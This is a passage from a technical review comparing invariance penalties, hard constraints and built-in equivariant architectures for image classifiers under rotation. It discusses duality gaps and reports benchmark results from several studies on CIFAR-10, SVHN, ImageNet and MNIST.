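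Xie and Smidt (2025) prove in *A Tale of Two Symmetries* that a hard constraint can create false minima in some nonlinear networks. If two neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, gradient descent updates them identically, so they stay identical. In an equivariant network, the weights for which this happens can divide the parameter space into regions that training cannot move between. If training starts in a region that doesn't contain the best solution, it never reaches it. In experiments where a perfect solution existed, removing the constraint sometimes let training find it. So although the linear theory finds extra critical points only for the penalty, a constrained model can be harder to train when the network is nonlinear.

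### Why a constraint does not automatically become a penalty

Yang and colleagues use Lagrangian duality to replace the constraint that the change stay within a small tolerance with a penalty of weight λ. For convex problems, duality guarantees that a suitable λ exists under mild conditions. Neural network training is not convex, so replacing the constraint with a penalty needs a separate justification.

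Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which no weight works. A model has one adjustable number x between 0 and π/2. Let its ordinary loss be cos x and its change in output sin x. If the tolerance is 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, with a loss of 0.87. The penalised loss is

cos x + λ sin x

For every λ, the penalised loss is lowest at an end of the range. If λ is below 1, the best x is π/2, where the loss is 0 but the change is 1. If λ is above 1, the best x is 0, where the change is 0 but the loss is 1. At λ = 1 the two ends tie, so no λ gives the compromise at π/6. Adapting λ during training with plain updates fails to converge on this example, but damped updates found the right x for every tolerance tested.

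The difficulty is smaller when the tolerance is zero. The constrained solution then has zero penalty, so the best penalised model's loss plus λR cannot exceed the constrained solution's loss. The penalised model's R is therefore at most that loss divided by λ, and shrinks to zero as λ grows. This does not require convexity, but it assumes that training finds the best model for each λ.

For positive tolerances, a very flexible class of models can close the duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest loss under the constraint and the best value that the penalised problem can give. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) shows that, under mild conditions, the gap is zero when the model can be any function. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, describe the flexibility this requires. Given any two functions in the class, the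 class must also contain one that follows the first on some inputs and the second on the rest.

In the cosine example, such a model could use x = 0 for half of the images and x = π/2 for the other half. Its average change would be 0.5 and its average loss 0.5, lower than the loss of 0.87 at x = π/6. A large network can approximate this splicing, so only a small gap remains. But the spliced model meets the tolerance only on average, with a change of 1 on half of the images. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) describes a related limit for non-convex problems, where the multipliers guarantee only an average over several models. Some methods therefore return a random mixture of classifiers instead of a single one.

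Enforcing a limit on every image needs more than one λ. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier, which is largest where the limit is hardest to meet. One of its examples limits how much rotating an image can change the output. Very large multipliers often belong to rare kinds of input, so the result depends heavily on whether those inputs were in the sample. The paper therefore caps the multipliers, which in effect lets a few examples exceed the limit. At a tolerance of zero, however, a single λ is enough in principle, because the changes are never negative and so their average is zero only if practically all of them are zero.

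The tolerance also depends on the scale of the output, as *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) notes, so a model can meet it just by shrinking its logits. The paper proposes dividing the change by a measure of how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input.

For exact invariance, the form of the constraint matters too. Barthakur and Chamon warn that rewriting an equality as "squared violation ≤ 0" invalidates the existing duality guarantees. The two-feature model shows what goes wrong. With the squared constraint d² ≤ 0, the penalty is a multiple of d², and no finite multiple makes d zero. With the constraint d = 0, the added term is μd, where μ can be positive or negative. Training then minimises

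½(d − D)² + μd

The solution is d = D − μ, which is exactly zero at μ = D = 0.4.

Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, use signed multipliers of this kind to train equivariant networks. Each layer is the sum of an equivariant part and an unrestricted part, and a number γᵢ multiplies the unrestricted part of layer i. The constraint requires every γᵢ to be zero. Training starts with every γᵢ at 1, so the weights can move freely at first. A layer's multiplier grows while its γᵢ is positive, which pushes γᵢ towards zero. Manolache and colleagues acknowledge that non-convexity can make this procedure's solution differ from that of the constrained problem, and they rely on the network being flexible enough to prevent this. Setting every γᵢ to zero after training makes the network exactly equivariant, and they prove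 that this changes the output very little if the γᵢ are already small.

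## Penalties and built-in symmetry compared on rotated images

In theory, a penalty and a hard constraint can have the same best model, so in practice the choice depends on which gets closer to that model in training. Three studies published between 2019 and 2022 compared them on rotated photographs. The studies used networks that are small by 2026 standards, and the first two got opposite results.

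### Rotations of up to 30 degrees

Yang and colleagues tested every network on their grid of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels. They applied the penalties to ResNet-32, a plain 32-layer network, and compared it mainly with a 44-layer group-convolution network that has quarter turns and mirror images built in.

Yang and colleagues also tested two networks on SVHN that learn to straighten an image before classifying it. A spatial transformer network estimates how far the image is turned and shifted, then reverses the change. An equivariant transformer network does this after a change of coordinates that converts rotations into shifts. They could not train either network to more than 86% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they left out those results.

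The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs. Adversarial training used the worst of ten random transformations.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 worst-case | SVHN natural | SVHN worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no rotated images | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Plain, random augmentation | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Plain, random augmentation and KL penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
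| Plain, adversarial training | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Plain, adversarial training and KL penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |
| Group convolution, no rotated images | 93.4 | 16.9 | 96.1 | 25.1 |
| Group convolution, random augmentation | 93.1 | 71.6 | 95.1 | 84.9 |
| Spatial transformer, random augmentation | – | – | 95.6 | 79.3 |
| Equivariant transformer, random augmentation | – | – | 95.6 | 84.2 |

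The plain network with adversarial training and the KL penalty beat the best specialised network by about six points on CIFAR-10 and eight on SVHN. Even a version that needs less computation, using one random transformation per image instead of a search, did better than group convolution on both datasets. On SVHN the penalised networks also had higher natural accuracy than the plain network trained without rotations, but on CIFAR-10 their natural accuracy was two or three points lower.

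With the same random augmentation, group convolution was 13 points ahead of the plain network on CIFAR-10, though some of that lead may come from its 12 extra layers. Adding the penalty raised the plain network's 58.3% by 15 points, so the architecture and the penalty helped by similar amounts. Yang and colleagues left combining the two to future work.

In the conference version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report slightly lower worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training alone (71.0%) and with the KL penalty added (76.6%). Squared distance stays at 77.1%, so it scores higher than KL in that version. The SVHN results in the table and the group convolution results are the same in both versions, so the penalty's lead over group convolution shrinks by less than a point.

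One system in the study scored higher than any penalised network, with a worst-case accuracy of 84.3% on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues built it from two plain networks, one that estimates the transformation and one that classifies the straightened image. But in that test, the program subtracted the estimated transformation from the one it was about to apply, so it transformed the original image only once. A real system receives an already tilted image and has to rotate it a second time, which adds blur and cuts off more of the picture. When the program did this, accuracy fell to 42.8%.

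### Rotations by every angle

Gandikota and colleagues turned each test image through the full circle in steps of one degree and counted it as correct only if the network was right at all 360 angles. They used three datasets:

- CIFAR-10, on which they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch;
- HAM10000, photographs of skin lesions, which have no natural upright position;
- CUB-200, photographs of 200 species of birds.

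For the last two, they fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet. They added the penalties to adversarial training with the worst of ten random rotations. The built-in methods included orbit mapping, which uses a fixed rule to turn each image to a standard pose, and pooling, which combines the internal features of four copies of the image at quarter-turn intervals.

| Method | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 worst | HAM10000 natural | HAM10000 worst | CUB-200 natural | CUB-200 worst |
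|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.0 | 40.1 | 1.3 | 93.8 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 8.1 |
| Random augmentation | 85.5 | 76.0 | 44.7 | 93.3 | 82.3 | 69.9 | 41.0 |
| Adversarial training | 69.3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 92.3 | 85.0 | 64.5 | 42.8 |
| Adversarial, KL penalty | 72.3 | 70.3 | 51.1 | 92.5 | 85.4 | 64.5 | 43.0 |
| Adversarial, logit pairing | 71.3 | 70.3 | 52.3 | 92.9 | 86.0 | 64.6 | 43.6 |
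| Equivariant transformer | 84.4 | 80.3 | 64.1 | 92.5 | 84.3 | 64.1 | 52.9 |
| Pooling | 93.6 | 66.5 | 20.2 | 93.2 | 88.2 | 76.8 | 59.0 |
| Pooling, augmentation | 91.4 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 93.4 | 88.1 | 73.5 | 62.8 |
| Orbit mapping | 88.0 | 84.1 | 68.6 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Orbit mapping, augmentation | 85.4 | 81.8 | 71.1 | 93.4 | 88.6 | 70.4 | 57.5 |
| Pooling, orbit mapping | 91.9 | 88.8 | 76.3 | 93.8 | 89.8 | 76.8 | 69.2 |
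| Pooling, orbit mapping, augmentation | 90.5 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 93.7 | 89.3 | 74.8 | 67.8 |

The penalties did clearly worse than built-in symmetry on rotated images. On CIFAR-10, they added only one or two points to adversarial training, and orbit mapping on an otherwise standard network scored 16 points higher than the better penalty. The gap was 15 points on the bird photographs but only two on the skin lesions, where the validation set had 1,103 images and the sampling error was about one point.

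Adversarial training over the full circle also lowered accuracy on upright CIFAR-10 photographs (natural accuracy) from 94.0% to 69.3%, and the penalties recovered no more than three points of that loss. Orbit mapping lowered natural accuracy by six points. When Gandikota and colleagues included the original images in the adversarial loss, natural accuracy recovered to 91.2%, but worst-case accuracy dropped to 17.2%.

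The best CIFAR-10 result combined pooling, orbit mapping and random rotations in training. The three complement one another because pooling is exact at quarter turns, orbit mapping removes most of the remaining tilt, and training on random rotations prepares the network for errors in orbit mapping. On CUB-200, where the networks were pretrained and the training set had only 5,994 images, adding random rotations made the combination slightly worse.

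### Why the two studies disagree

The range of rotations probably matters most. Orbit mapping calculates an angle and turns the image back, which is no harder for a tilt of 170 degrees than for one of 5. A plain network has to learn from examples what each object looks like at every angle. The search for the worst rotation during training is also coarser over a full circle. With ten draws, the angles worse than the worst one drawn cover an average of about 5 degrees when the range is 60 degrees, and 33 degrees when it is a full circle.

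The equivariant transformer appears in both studies, and its ranking against the penalised network changes with the range of rotation. It scored eight points lower on SVHN, where images were rotated by up to 30 degrees, and 12 points higher on CIFAR-10, where they were rotated by any angle. The datasets differ, so this is only suggestive, but the change is in the expected direction.

Yang and colleagues also chose a range of angles where the rotations built into their group-convolution network were of almost no use, because 0 degrees was the only quarter turn among the 31 angles in their grid. The network's guarantee did not cover any tilted test image, which is why its worst-case accuracy was only 16.9% without rotated training images. Pooling over quarter turns had the same weakness in the other study and reached 20.2% without augmentation. Even on rotated handwritten digits, Gandikota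 and colleagues found that orbit mapping raised the worst-case accuracy of a network with four built-in rotations from 96.8% to 98.3%.

Their adversarially trained networks, on the other hand, may have been poorly trained. They repeated part of the CIFAR-10 comparison with a small convolutional network of five layers:

| Method | Small network, natural | Small network, worst-case | ResNet-18, natural | ResNet-18, worst-case |
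|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.1 | 0.6 | 94.0 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial training | 73.0 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 50.2 |
| Orbit mapping | 76.1 | 49.6 | 88.0 | 68.6 |
| Orbit mapping, augmentation | 74.3 | 53.4 | 85.4 | 71.1 |

With the small network, adversarial training was slightly ahead of orbit mapping without augmentation. Switching to a ResNet-18 improved orbit mapping by 19 points but did not help adversarial training, whose natural accuracy fell. The ResNet-18 can represent far more than the small network, so it should have done at least as well with adversarial training, and optimisation is the likely reason it did not. The ResNet-18 started with a learning rate of 0.1 and the small network with 0.01, and the schedule halved the rate whenever the validation loss stopped improving for five epochs. Better settings might have brought the penalised networks closer to orbit mapping,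 though nobody has shown how much closer.

The interpolation method changed the comparison even more. The main results use bilinear interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel and leaves jagged edges, while bicubic interpolation gives a smoother result than either. The table shows the worst-case accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the test images were rotated using each method.

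| Method | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 37.0 | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial, logit pairing | 34.0 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| Orbit mapping | 34.6 | 68.6 | 74.5 |
| Orbit mapping, augmentation | 66.2 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Pooling, orbit mapping, augmentation | 74.5 | 80.1 | 83.8 |

With nearest-neighbour rotation, plain orbit mapping loses its 16-point lead over the penalty. When augmentation is added to orbit mapping, the lead returns and grows to 32 points, but the augmented networks had been trained on images with jagged edges because their random rotations also used nearest-neighbour interpolation. The penalised networks had not, since their adversarial training used bilinear interpolation.

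Neither study gave the specialised networks a penalty. Yang and colleagues trained theirs with random augmentation at most, whereas they trained the plain network with a search and a penalty, and chose the weight λ by its accuracy on the test images. Gandikota and colleagues combined orbit mapping with augmentation and pooling but not with a penalty. Both studies therefore treat the two methods as alternatives, although they can be used together.

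### Adding the penalty to specialised networks

Wang and colleagues combined penalties with built-in symmetry. They trained a plain ResNet-34, a group-convolution network, a spatial transformer and an equivariant transformer on CIFAR-10, each in three ways. The first used no rotated images. The second paired each image with a copy rotated by 60 degrees and penalised the squared distance between the two outputs. The third used the same penalty but chose the copy, from rotations of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, that had the highest loss.

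They then rotated the test images in steps of 15 degrees. Each cell gives the average accuracy in per cent, first within 60 degrees of upright and then over the full circle.

| Network | No rotated images | 60-degree copy and penalty | Highest-loss copy and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45.4 / 31.2 | 66.5 / 48.1 | 71.1 / 52.8 |
| Group convolution | 38.5 / 26.7 | 72.2 / 54.4 | 73.8 / 55.0 |
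| Spatial transformer | 45.9 / 32.1 | 58.3 / 40.2 | 62.9 / 42.7 |
| Equivariant transformer | 56.9 / 39.5 | 65.1 / 52.6 | 57.7 / 46.1 |

The penalised plain network scored 71.1%, well above every specialised network without a penalty. Group convolution with the penalty did best, but it beat the penalised plain network by less than three points. The equivariant transformer gained little from the highest-loss copies within 60 degrees of upright, so a penalty does not help every architecture equally.

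Much of the plain network's gain probably comes from the rotated training images rather than the penalty. The first column has neither, so separating their effects would require a column with rotated images and no penalty. When Wang and colleagues tested different penalties on CIFAR-10, rotated training images alone brought most of the gain in worst-case accuracy, and the squared-distance penalty added only two points.

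The group-convolution network also cannot have been invariant to quarter turns, given its reported accuracies. If it were, its accuracy would repeat every 90 degrees, so the 24 test angles could produce only six different accuracies. The nine angles within 60 degrees of upright include each of these six at most twice, so their average could be at most 12/9 of the full-circle average of 26.7%, or 35.6%. The reported figure is 38.5%. A layer that keeps every second pixel may have broken the symmetry. The comparison is therefore between a plain network and one with rotated filters but no exact guarantee of invariance.

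These figures are averages over angles, and a network can have a high average even if it misclassifies most images at one angle or another. In Gandikota and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, random augmentation had higher average accuracy than adversarial training (76.0% against 68.5%) but lower worst-case accuracy (44.7% against 50.2%).

### Larger networks in 2025 and 2026

A conference reviewer asked why Yang and colleagues had not used a larger dataset such as ImageNet, and warned that results from CIFAR-10 and SVHN might be biased. Recent work uses larger datasets, but it mostly compares built-in symmetry with ordinary training or with augmentation.

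*GMR-Conv* (2025) builds filters from concentric rings, which look the same at every angle. The table compares its ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, with that of a plain network and a conventional equivariant network.

| Network | Weights | Original images | Rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 million | 74.2 | 28.4 |
| Equivariant ResNet-50 | 26.1 million | 73.5 | 42.4 |
| Ring filters | 18.1 million | 73.1 | 69.7 |

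The ring filters scored about one point lower on the original images and 41 points higher on rotated ones, with fewer weights. They are also less weak than the conventional design at angles between quarter turns. An older kind of symmetric filter reached 53.8% on rotated images but only 63.5% on the originals, so the gain depends on how the symmetry is built in.

*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares a built-in design with augmentation more directly. It trained VMamba, a recent image network, and a rotation-equivariant version on 100 ImageNet classes, using four ranges of random rotation for each network. When trained with rotations over the full circle, the ordinary version scored between 85.0% and 86.5% at the four quarter turns, and its accuracy on upright images fell from 88.0% to 86.5%. The equivariant version stayed between 88.4% and 88.6% under every range.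 Quarter turns are the most favourable test for a built-in symmetry because they need no interpolation.

Built-in symmetry can also help when rotation is not the main difficulty. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tested ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on nine datasets. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, making the network and its output equivariant to quarter turns raised validation accuracy from 56.1% to 71.4%, while training the ordinary network on quarter-turned copies lowered it to 47.0%. A version with an invariant output reached only 63.8%. Orientation carries information in ordinary photographs, and an equivariant output can keep that information. Random rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on seven of the nine datasets.

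None of these three comparisons includes a penalty on changes in output, but two other papers use methods closer to one. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* fine-tuned released ImageNet models with an adjustable, approximate form of equivariance. On every model tested, this was more accurate on rotated images than the alternatives, which included a learned standard pose. *A Regularization-Guided Equivariant Approach for Image Restoration* (2025) keeps ordinary convolutional layers and adds a penalty that pushes their feature maps towards the pattern group convolution would produce, to avoid the loss of precision in strictly equivariant layers. However, it repairs damaged images instead of classifying them, and it penalises the inner layers instead of the largest change in the final output.

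### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would train at least a plain network and a specialised one, each with and without the penalty, on the same range of rotations with the same interpolation. Comparing the same network with and without the penalty would show the penalty's effect, and comparing the two networks under the same training would show the architecture's effect. If the penalty helped both networks equally, there would be good reason to use it with the specialised architecture, but if it helped only the plain network, the penalty and the architecture would be substitutes.

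The size of the networks is harder to equalise. Group convolution needs more computation than an ordinary network with the same number of weights, so two networks can't match in both weights and computation. The test would have to run once with equal numbers of weights and once with equal training time, including the time the penalty takes to search for the largest change. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) deliberately favours the ordinary network in a small artificial task. That network has about six times as many weights as the equivariant one and trains on random rotations over a range that widens in steps to the whole group. If the equivariant network still wins at the widest range, its advantage can't be explained by its size or by angles missing from the ordinary network's training.

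Each method should also get the same number of tuning runs, with settings chosen on held-out images. This applies to the learning rate as well as λ, given what happened to the adversarially trained ResNet-18.

The test should cover both small tilts and the full 360-degree range, since the ranking seems to depend on the range. It should also include an interpolation method that no network saw in training. Results for quarter turns and for the angles between them should be in separate columns. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* similarly reports four main angles separately on ImageNet and treats the average over all rotations only as a diluted control.

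## Which approach holds up when the test data shift

Test data can shift in two ways that matter for invariance. The transformation can be new, as when a network trained on upright dogs is tested on tilted ones. The objects can also be new, as when a network trained on handwritten digits is tested on pictures of clothing, where a rotation should still leave the output unchanged. A built-in constraint covers both cases by design, as long as the rotation belongs to the group of transformations it was built for. Augmentation and penalties act only on the training data, so experiments are needed to measure how far their effect carries over.

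### Orientations missing from training

If a model is exactly equivariant and the task has the same symmetry, the model must do equally well at every orientation, including those it never saw. Let F(x) be its prediction and T(x) the correct answer, and suppose that both turn with the input. For any rotation g,

‖F(g·x) − T(g·x)‖² = ‖ρ(g)F(x) − ρ(g)T(x)‖²

= ‖ρ(g)(F(x) − T(x))‖²

= ‖F(x) − T(x)‖²

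The last line holds because rotating a vector does not change its length. The proof holds for any weights, so the errors are equal even before training. For an invariant classifier, the losses are equal because transforming the input changes neither the scores nor the label.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* tested this on world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. An encoder turns the scene into a list of numbers, called its latent state, and a predictor computes the next latent state. The networks trained on a limited range of orientations, such as 0 to 90 degrees, then predicted changes in held-out scenes at other orientations. The error is scaled so that predicting no change scores 1.

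The equivariant network's error at the worst unseen orientation was 1.00 times its error at the familiar ones. For a plain network with several times as many weights, the median ratio over five runs was 12.7 in a simulator where a robot pushes a block across a table, and 17.2 for 3D point clouds. On recorded movements of a real robot arm, the plain network's average error over random rotations was 11.4 times its error at the arm's usual orientations. The equivariant network's ratio on the same recordings was again 1.00.

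An equivariant network can have the same error at every orientation and still be less accurate than a plain network within the training range. With 512 training examples of point clouds, the equivariant network had an error of 0.43 at every orientation. The plain network had an error of 0.22 at the training orientations and 3.15 over all rotations, so it was the better choice when the test data stayed within the training range. In another test, objects exerted a twisting force on each other that the equivariant network's layers could not compute exactly. Its error within the training range was 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the plain network.

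Augmentation closed most of the gap once it covered every rotation. In a simpler version of the task without an encoder, it reduced the plain network's ratio from 67 to 1.06 in two dimensions and from 951 to 1.46 in three. Random rotations over only half the circle did not work. The ratio was 30 for a small network with few scenes. It rose to 49 with 16 times as many scenes and a network about 300 times the size of the equivariant one, because the error fell faster at the covered angles than at the others.

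One experiment kept the encoder exactly equivariant, left the predictor unconstrained, and penalised the average mismatch between rotating before the prediction and rotating after it. The penalty removed 54% of the excess error at unseen orientations.

Some built-in methods also fell short because they covered only part of the group. Averaging a plain network's outputs over 4, 12 and 60 rotations in three dimensions gave ratios of 466, 96 and 1.16, respectively. Rotating each input to a standard pose gave a ratio of 1.00.

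All these experiments ran on a laptop, and most of the artificial data followed rules that the equivariant network could represent exactly. The proof holds for networks of any size, but the plain network's ratios of 12.7 and 17.2 might be quite different in a large model.

### When training on every transformation is enough

There is theoretical support for the importance of coverage. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, consider test data in which one transformation T applies to every input, such as photographs from a camera mounted at a fixed tilt. They want a classifier h whose error is small for the worst such T:

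sup Pr [ h(T(x)) ≠ y ], with T ranging over all the transformations

Worst-case accuracy is stricter than accuracy under one fixed transformation, because it uses the worst transformation for each image. Suppose a classifier gets each of 30 images wrong at exactly one of 30 angles, and the angle is different for each image. Its worst-case accuracy is zero, but at any one of those angles it gets 29 of the 30 images right, or 97%. If a camera's tilt is unknown but constant, worst-case accuracy can therefore be far lower than the accuracy the classifier would actually achieve.

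Montasser and colleagues show that if some available classifier is right for every input under every transformation, ordinary training on all the transformed copies is enough and no penalty is needed. If no such classifier exists, they choose the one with the smallest training error when the worst single transformation is applied to every example. For a finite set of transformations, a program can do this by alternating ordinary training with a step that gives more weight to the transformations that cause the most errors.

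The number of training examples they need is at most of the order of

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where ε is the permitted excess error and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. V is the VC dimension of the classifiers combined with the transformations, which is the largest number of inputs that these combinations can label in every possible way. Adding transformations can make V much larger. In one construction the classifiers alone have a VC dimension of 1, but V is as large as one likes, and any method that must pick one of the original classifiers needs a number of examples proportional to V.

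Rotations do not always increase V. On a pixel grid, each pixel of the rotated image is a weighted average of the original pixels, so a rotation is a matrix R. If a classifier first multiplies the image by a matrix W, rotating the image beforehand replaces W with WR, and the resulting classifier already belongs to the original class of classifiers.

Montasser and colleagues list convolutional networks among the models this covers, but the argument works only if the first layer can be any matrix. A convolution applied to a rotated image is generally not another convolution of the original, so the lemma as stated does not apply to these networks. The bound is also too loose to give useful numbers for modern networks, which usually have far more weights than training images.

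### From digits to clothing

When the objects themselves are new, the correct labels may not help to test a model, but one can still measure whether its output stays constant. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, used three measures, each computed over the images x and the transformations g in a group:

- **Predictive distribution invariance** is the KL divergence between the label probabilities for x and those for g·x.
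- **Logit invariance** is half the squared distance between the two lists of logits, ½‖f(x) − f(g·x)‖².
- **Saliency invariance similarity** compares the pixels on which the two answers depend. A program computes a map of the influential pixels for x and for g·x, turns the latter map back, and takes the cosine similarity of the two. A value of 1 means that they match.

Zero means no change for both the KL divergence and the logit measure, but a confident network can have a small KL divergence even when its logits change a lot.

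The experiments used small five-layer networks trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, leaving out the 9s, with random quarter turns. One network shared its first-layer weights across the four orientations and then pooled over them, which builds in the invariance. Another used augmentation alone, and a third added an average penalty on the squared change in logits. A second set of networks did the same for three sideways shifts that wrap around the edge of the image. The results are averages over four runs.

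| Transformations | Method | Accuracy (%) | Change in logits | KL divergence | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | Built in | 94.6 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Quarter turns | Penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| Shifts | Built in | 96.6 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Shifts | Augmentation | 96.2 | 50.8 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
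| Shifts | Penalty | 93.1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.95 |

The augmented network was almost as accurate as the one with built-in invariance, but it processed each orientation differently. Its internal features for the four versions of one digit could be far apart and still all fall within the region for the correct label, and the ordinary loss does not discourage this.

The penalised network came close to the network with built-in invariance on all three measures of invariance but lost more than six points of accuracy on rotated digits. Part of that loss may come from the penalty weight, which Moskalev and colleagues tuned until the saliency similarity reached 0.95. A smaller weight might have reduced accuracy less, as it did in Huang and colleagues' tests on rotated digits.

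Moskalev and colleagues then shifted the test data gradually from digits to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The augmented network's KL divergence rose quickly, even under a slight shift. The network trained with the penalty kept a low divergence under a severe shift, as did the network with built-in invariance. Unlike augmentation, the penalty had therefore produced invariance to rotation that carried over to objects absent from the training data.

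The accuracy results were less favourable. The built-in network kept a larger share of its original accuracy than the augmented one did. The penalised network did too for sideways shifts, but not for rotations. Moskalev and colleagues suggest this is because models that are less accurate on familiar data also tend to be less accurate on shifted data.

### Does the penalty remove useful sensitivity too?

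Moskalev and colleagues argue that the penalty works partly by making the network less responsive to any change in its input, including rotation. This would explain both the steady outputs on clothing and the lost accuracy.

Their proof considers a single linear layer, f(x) = Wx, with one image x, one transformation G and no loss except the penalty. Let e = x − Gx be the difference between the image and its transformed copy. Training in very small steps then gives

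W(t) = W(0) exp(−e eᵀ t)

where t is the training time. The matrix e eᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, ‖e‖². The layer's response to a change in the direction of e shrinks by the factor exp(−‖e‖² t), while its response to any change at right angles to e stays exactly as it was. The proposition itself is weaker than the general argument, since it says only that the largest singular value of W, the layer's strongest response to an input change of unit length, does not grow.

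In the model with two input features, for example, the penalty on its own would move the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 each. This removes the model's sensitivity to swapping the features without changing its response to their sum. If x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1, the output changes by 0.4 with the old weights and stays the same with the new ones. If both rise by 1, the output changes by 1 with either set of weights.

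Using many images and all the quarter turns removes more directions. Each image in the experiment had 36 × 36 = 1,296 pixels. In an invariant linear layer, any four pixels that quarter turns map onto one another must have equal weights, so the layer can respond to only 324 independent patterns. A linear layer with the symmetry built in has the same restriction, so the linear theory cannot explain why the penalty reduced accuracy when the built-in design did not.

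Moskalev and colleagues also measured how strongly the logits of their trained networks responded to the most influential small change in the pixels. The response was considerably smaller with a penalty than with augmentation alone, for both groups and for three versions of the penalty. This fits their argument, but there are other possible explanations. The most influential change may have been one that a rotation produces, which is a response the penalty was meant to reduce. Halving every logit would also halve the response without changing any answer. They compared the penalised networks only with augmented ones, and a comparison with the network that has invariance built in would have helped.

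A different experiment, in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017), separates wanted from unwanted sensitivity. The method groups training images that show the same object and have the same label, and penalises the variance of the logits within each group. For a pair of images with outputs a and b, this variance is (a − b)²/4, so the method penalises the average squared distance between outputs for pairs that occur in the data.

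In one test, a network learned from about 290 photographs of ten people to tell whether a person was wearing glasses. Its outputs varied both within groups (photographs of the same person) and between groups. Weight decay reduced both kinds of variation, as a general loss of sensitivity would, and the ratio of within-group to between-group variance did not fall as weight decay increased. The conditional variance penalty lowered this ratio, so it mainly reduced the unwanted within-group variation, though it could also have reduced useful sensitivity to a lesser extent.

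### How a small remaining difference grows

In the same test, the invariance learned from the training photographs carried over largely, but not fully, to new people. Without the penalty, the variance within groups was about 19 for both the people in the training photographs and new people. With it, the variance was 0.01 for the training people and 0.70 for new people, which is 70 times as high. The penalty also reduced the test error from 18.1% to 15.1%.

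The two-feature model shows what a remaining difference can do when the data shift. Its output is

f(x) = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½d(x₁ − x₂)

where d = w₁ − w₂. Suppose the world is truly symmetric, so that the correct answer depends only on x₁ + x₂. The last term is then pure error, and its mean square is

¼ d² · Var(x₁ − x₂)

In the training data, the variance of x₁ − x₂ is 2. Label noise gave the unpenalised model a difference of 0.4 between its weights on x₁ and x₂, which a penalty with λ = 1 reduced to 0.08. The remaining difference adds an error of 0.0032, which is hard to notice in an ordinary test. If the variance of x₁ − x₂ grows a hundredfold in use, that error grows to 0.32.

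| λ | Difference d | Error on familiar data | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0032 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.0098 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 |
| Hard constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the error at 0.0032 after the shift requires d to be 0.008, which takes a weight λ of about 12. The weight has to grow roughly tenfold because the typical size of x₁ − x₂ has grown tenfold. A large weight has no drawback in this model because the symmetry is exact, but it would have one if the symmetry held only in part.

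The hard constraint protects only against shifts in x₁ − x₂. If noise had left the sum of the weights wrong by 0.08, and the variance of x₁ + x₂ grew a hundredfold, the constrained model would also have an error of 0.32.

### Matching the penalty weight to the expected shift

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen derive a similar rule for λ. They divide the content of an image into core features, which depend on the object, and style features, such as posture or picture quality, whose connection with the label may change. Let ξ be the squared size of a shift in style, relative to the natural variance of style within a group. For small shifts,

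worst-case loss ≈ ordinary loss + √ξ × (standard deviation of the loss within a group)

The right weight for this penalty is therefore √ξ, which is the size of the expected shift in standard deviations.

Suppose there is a single style feature with a standard deviation of s, and the loss rises by b for each unit of style. A shift of two standard deviations then raises the loss by 2bs. The standard deviation of the loss is bs, so a penalty weight of 2 adds exactly that amount. This rule assumes the loss is linear in style, so it can fail for large shifts. For shifts of unlimited size, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove a separate result for logistic regression in which style affects the image linearly. The worst-case loss is infinite without the penalty, but with an infinite λ and enough grouped examples, it approaches the lowest value that any choice of model weights can give.

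The penalty was tested on tasks where the training data linked the label to something irrelevant. For example, photographs of people with glasses had lower picture quality than the others. In the shifted test data, this link was reversed or absent. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

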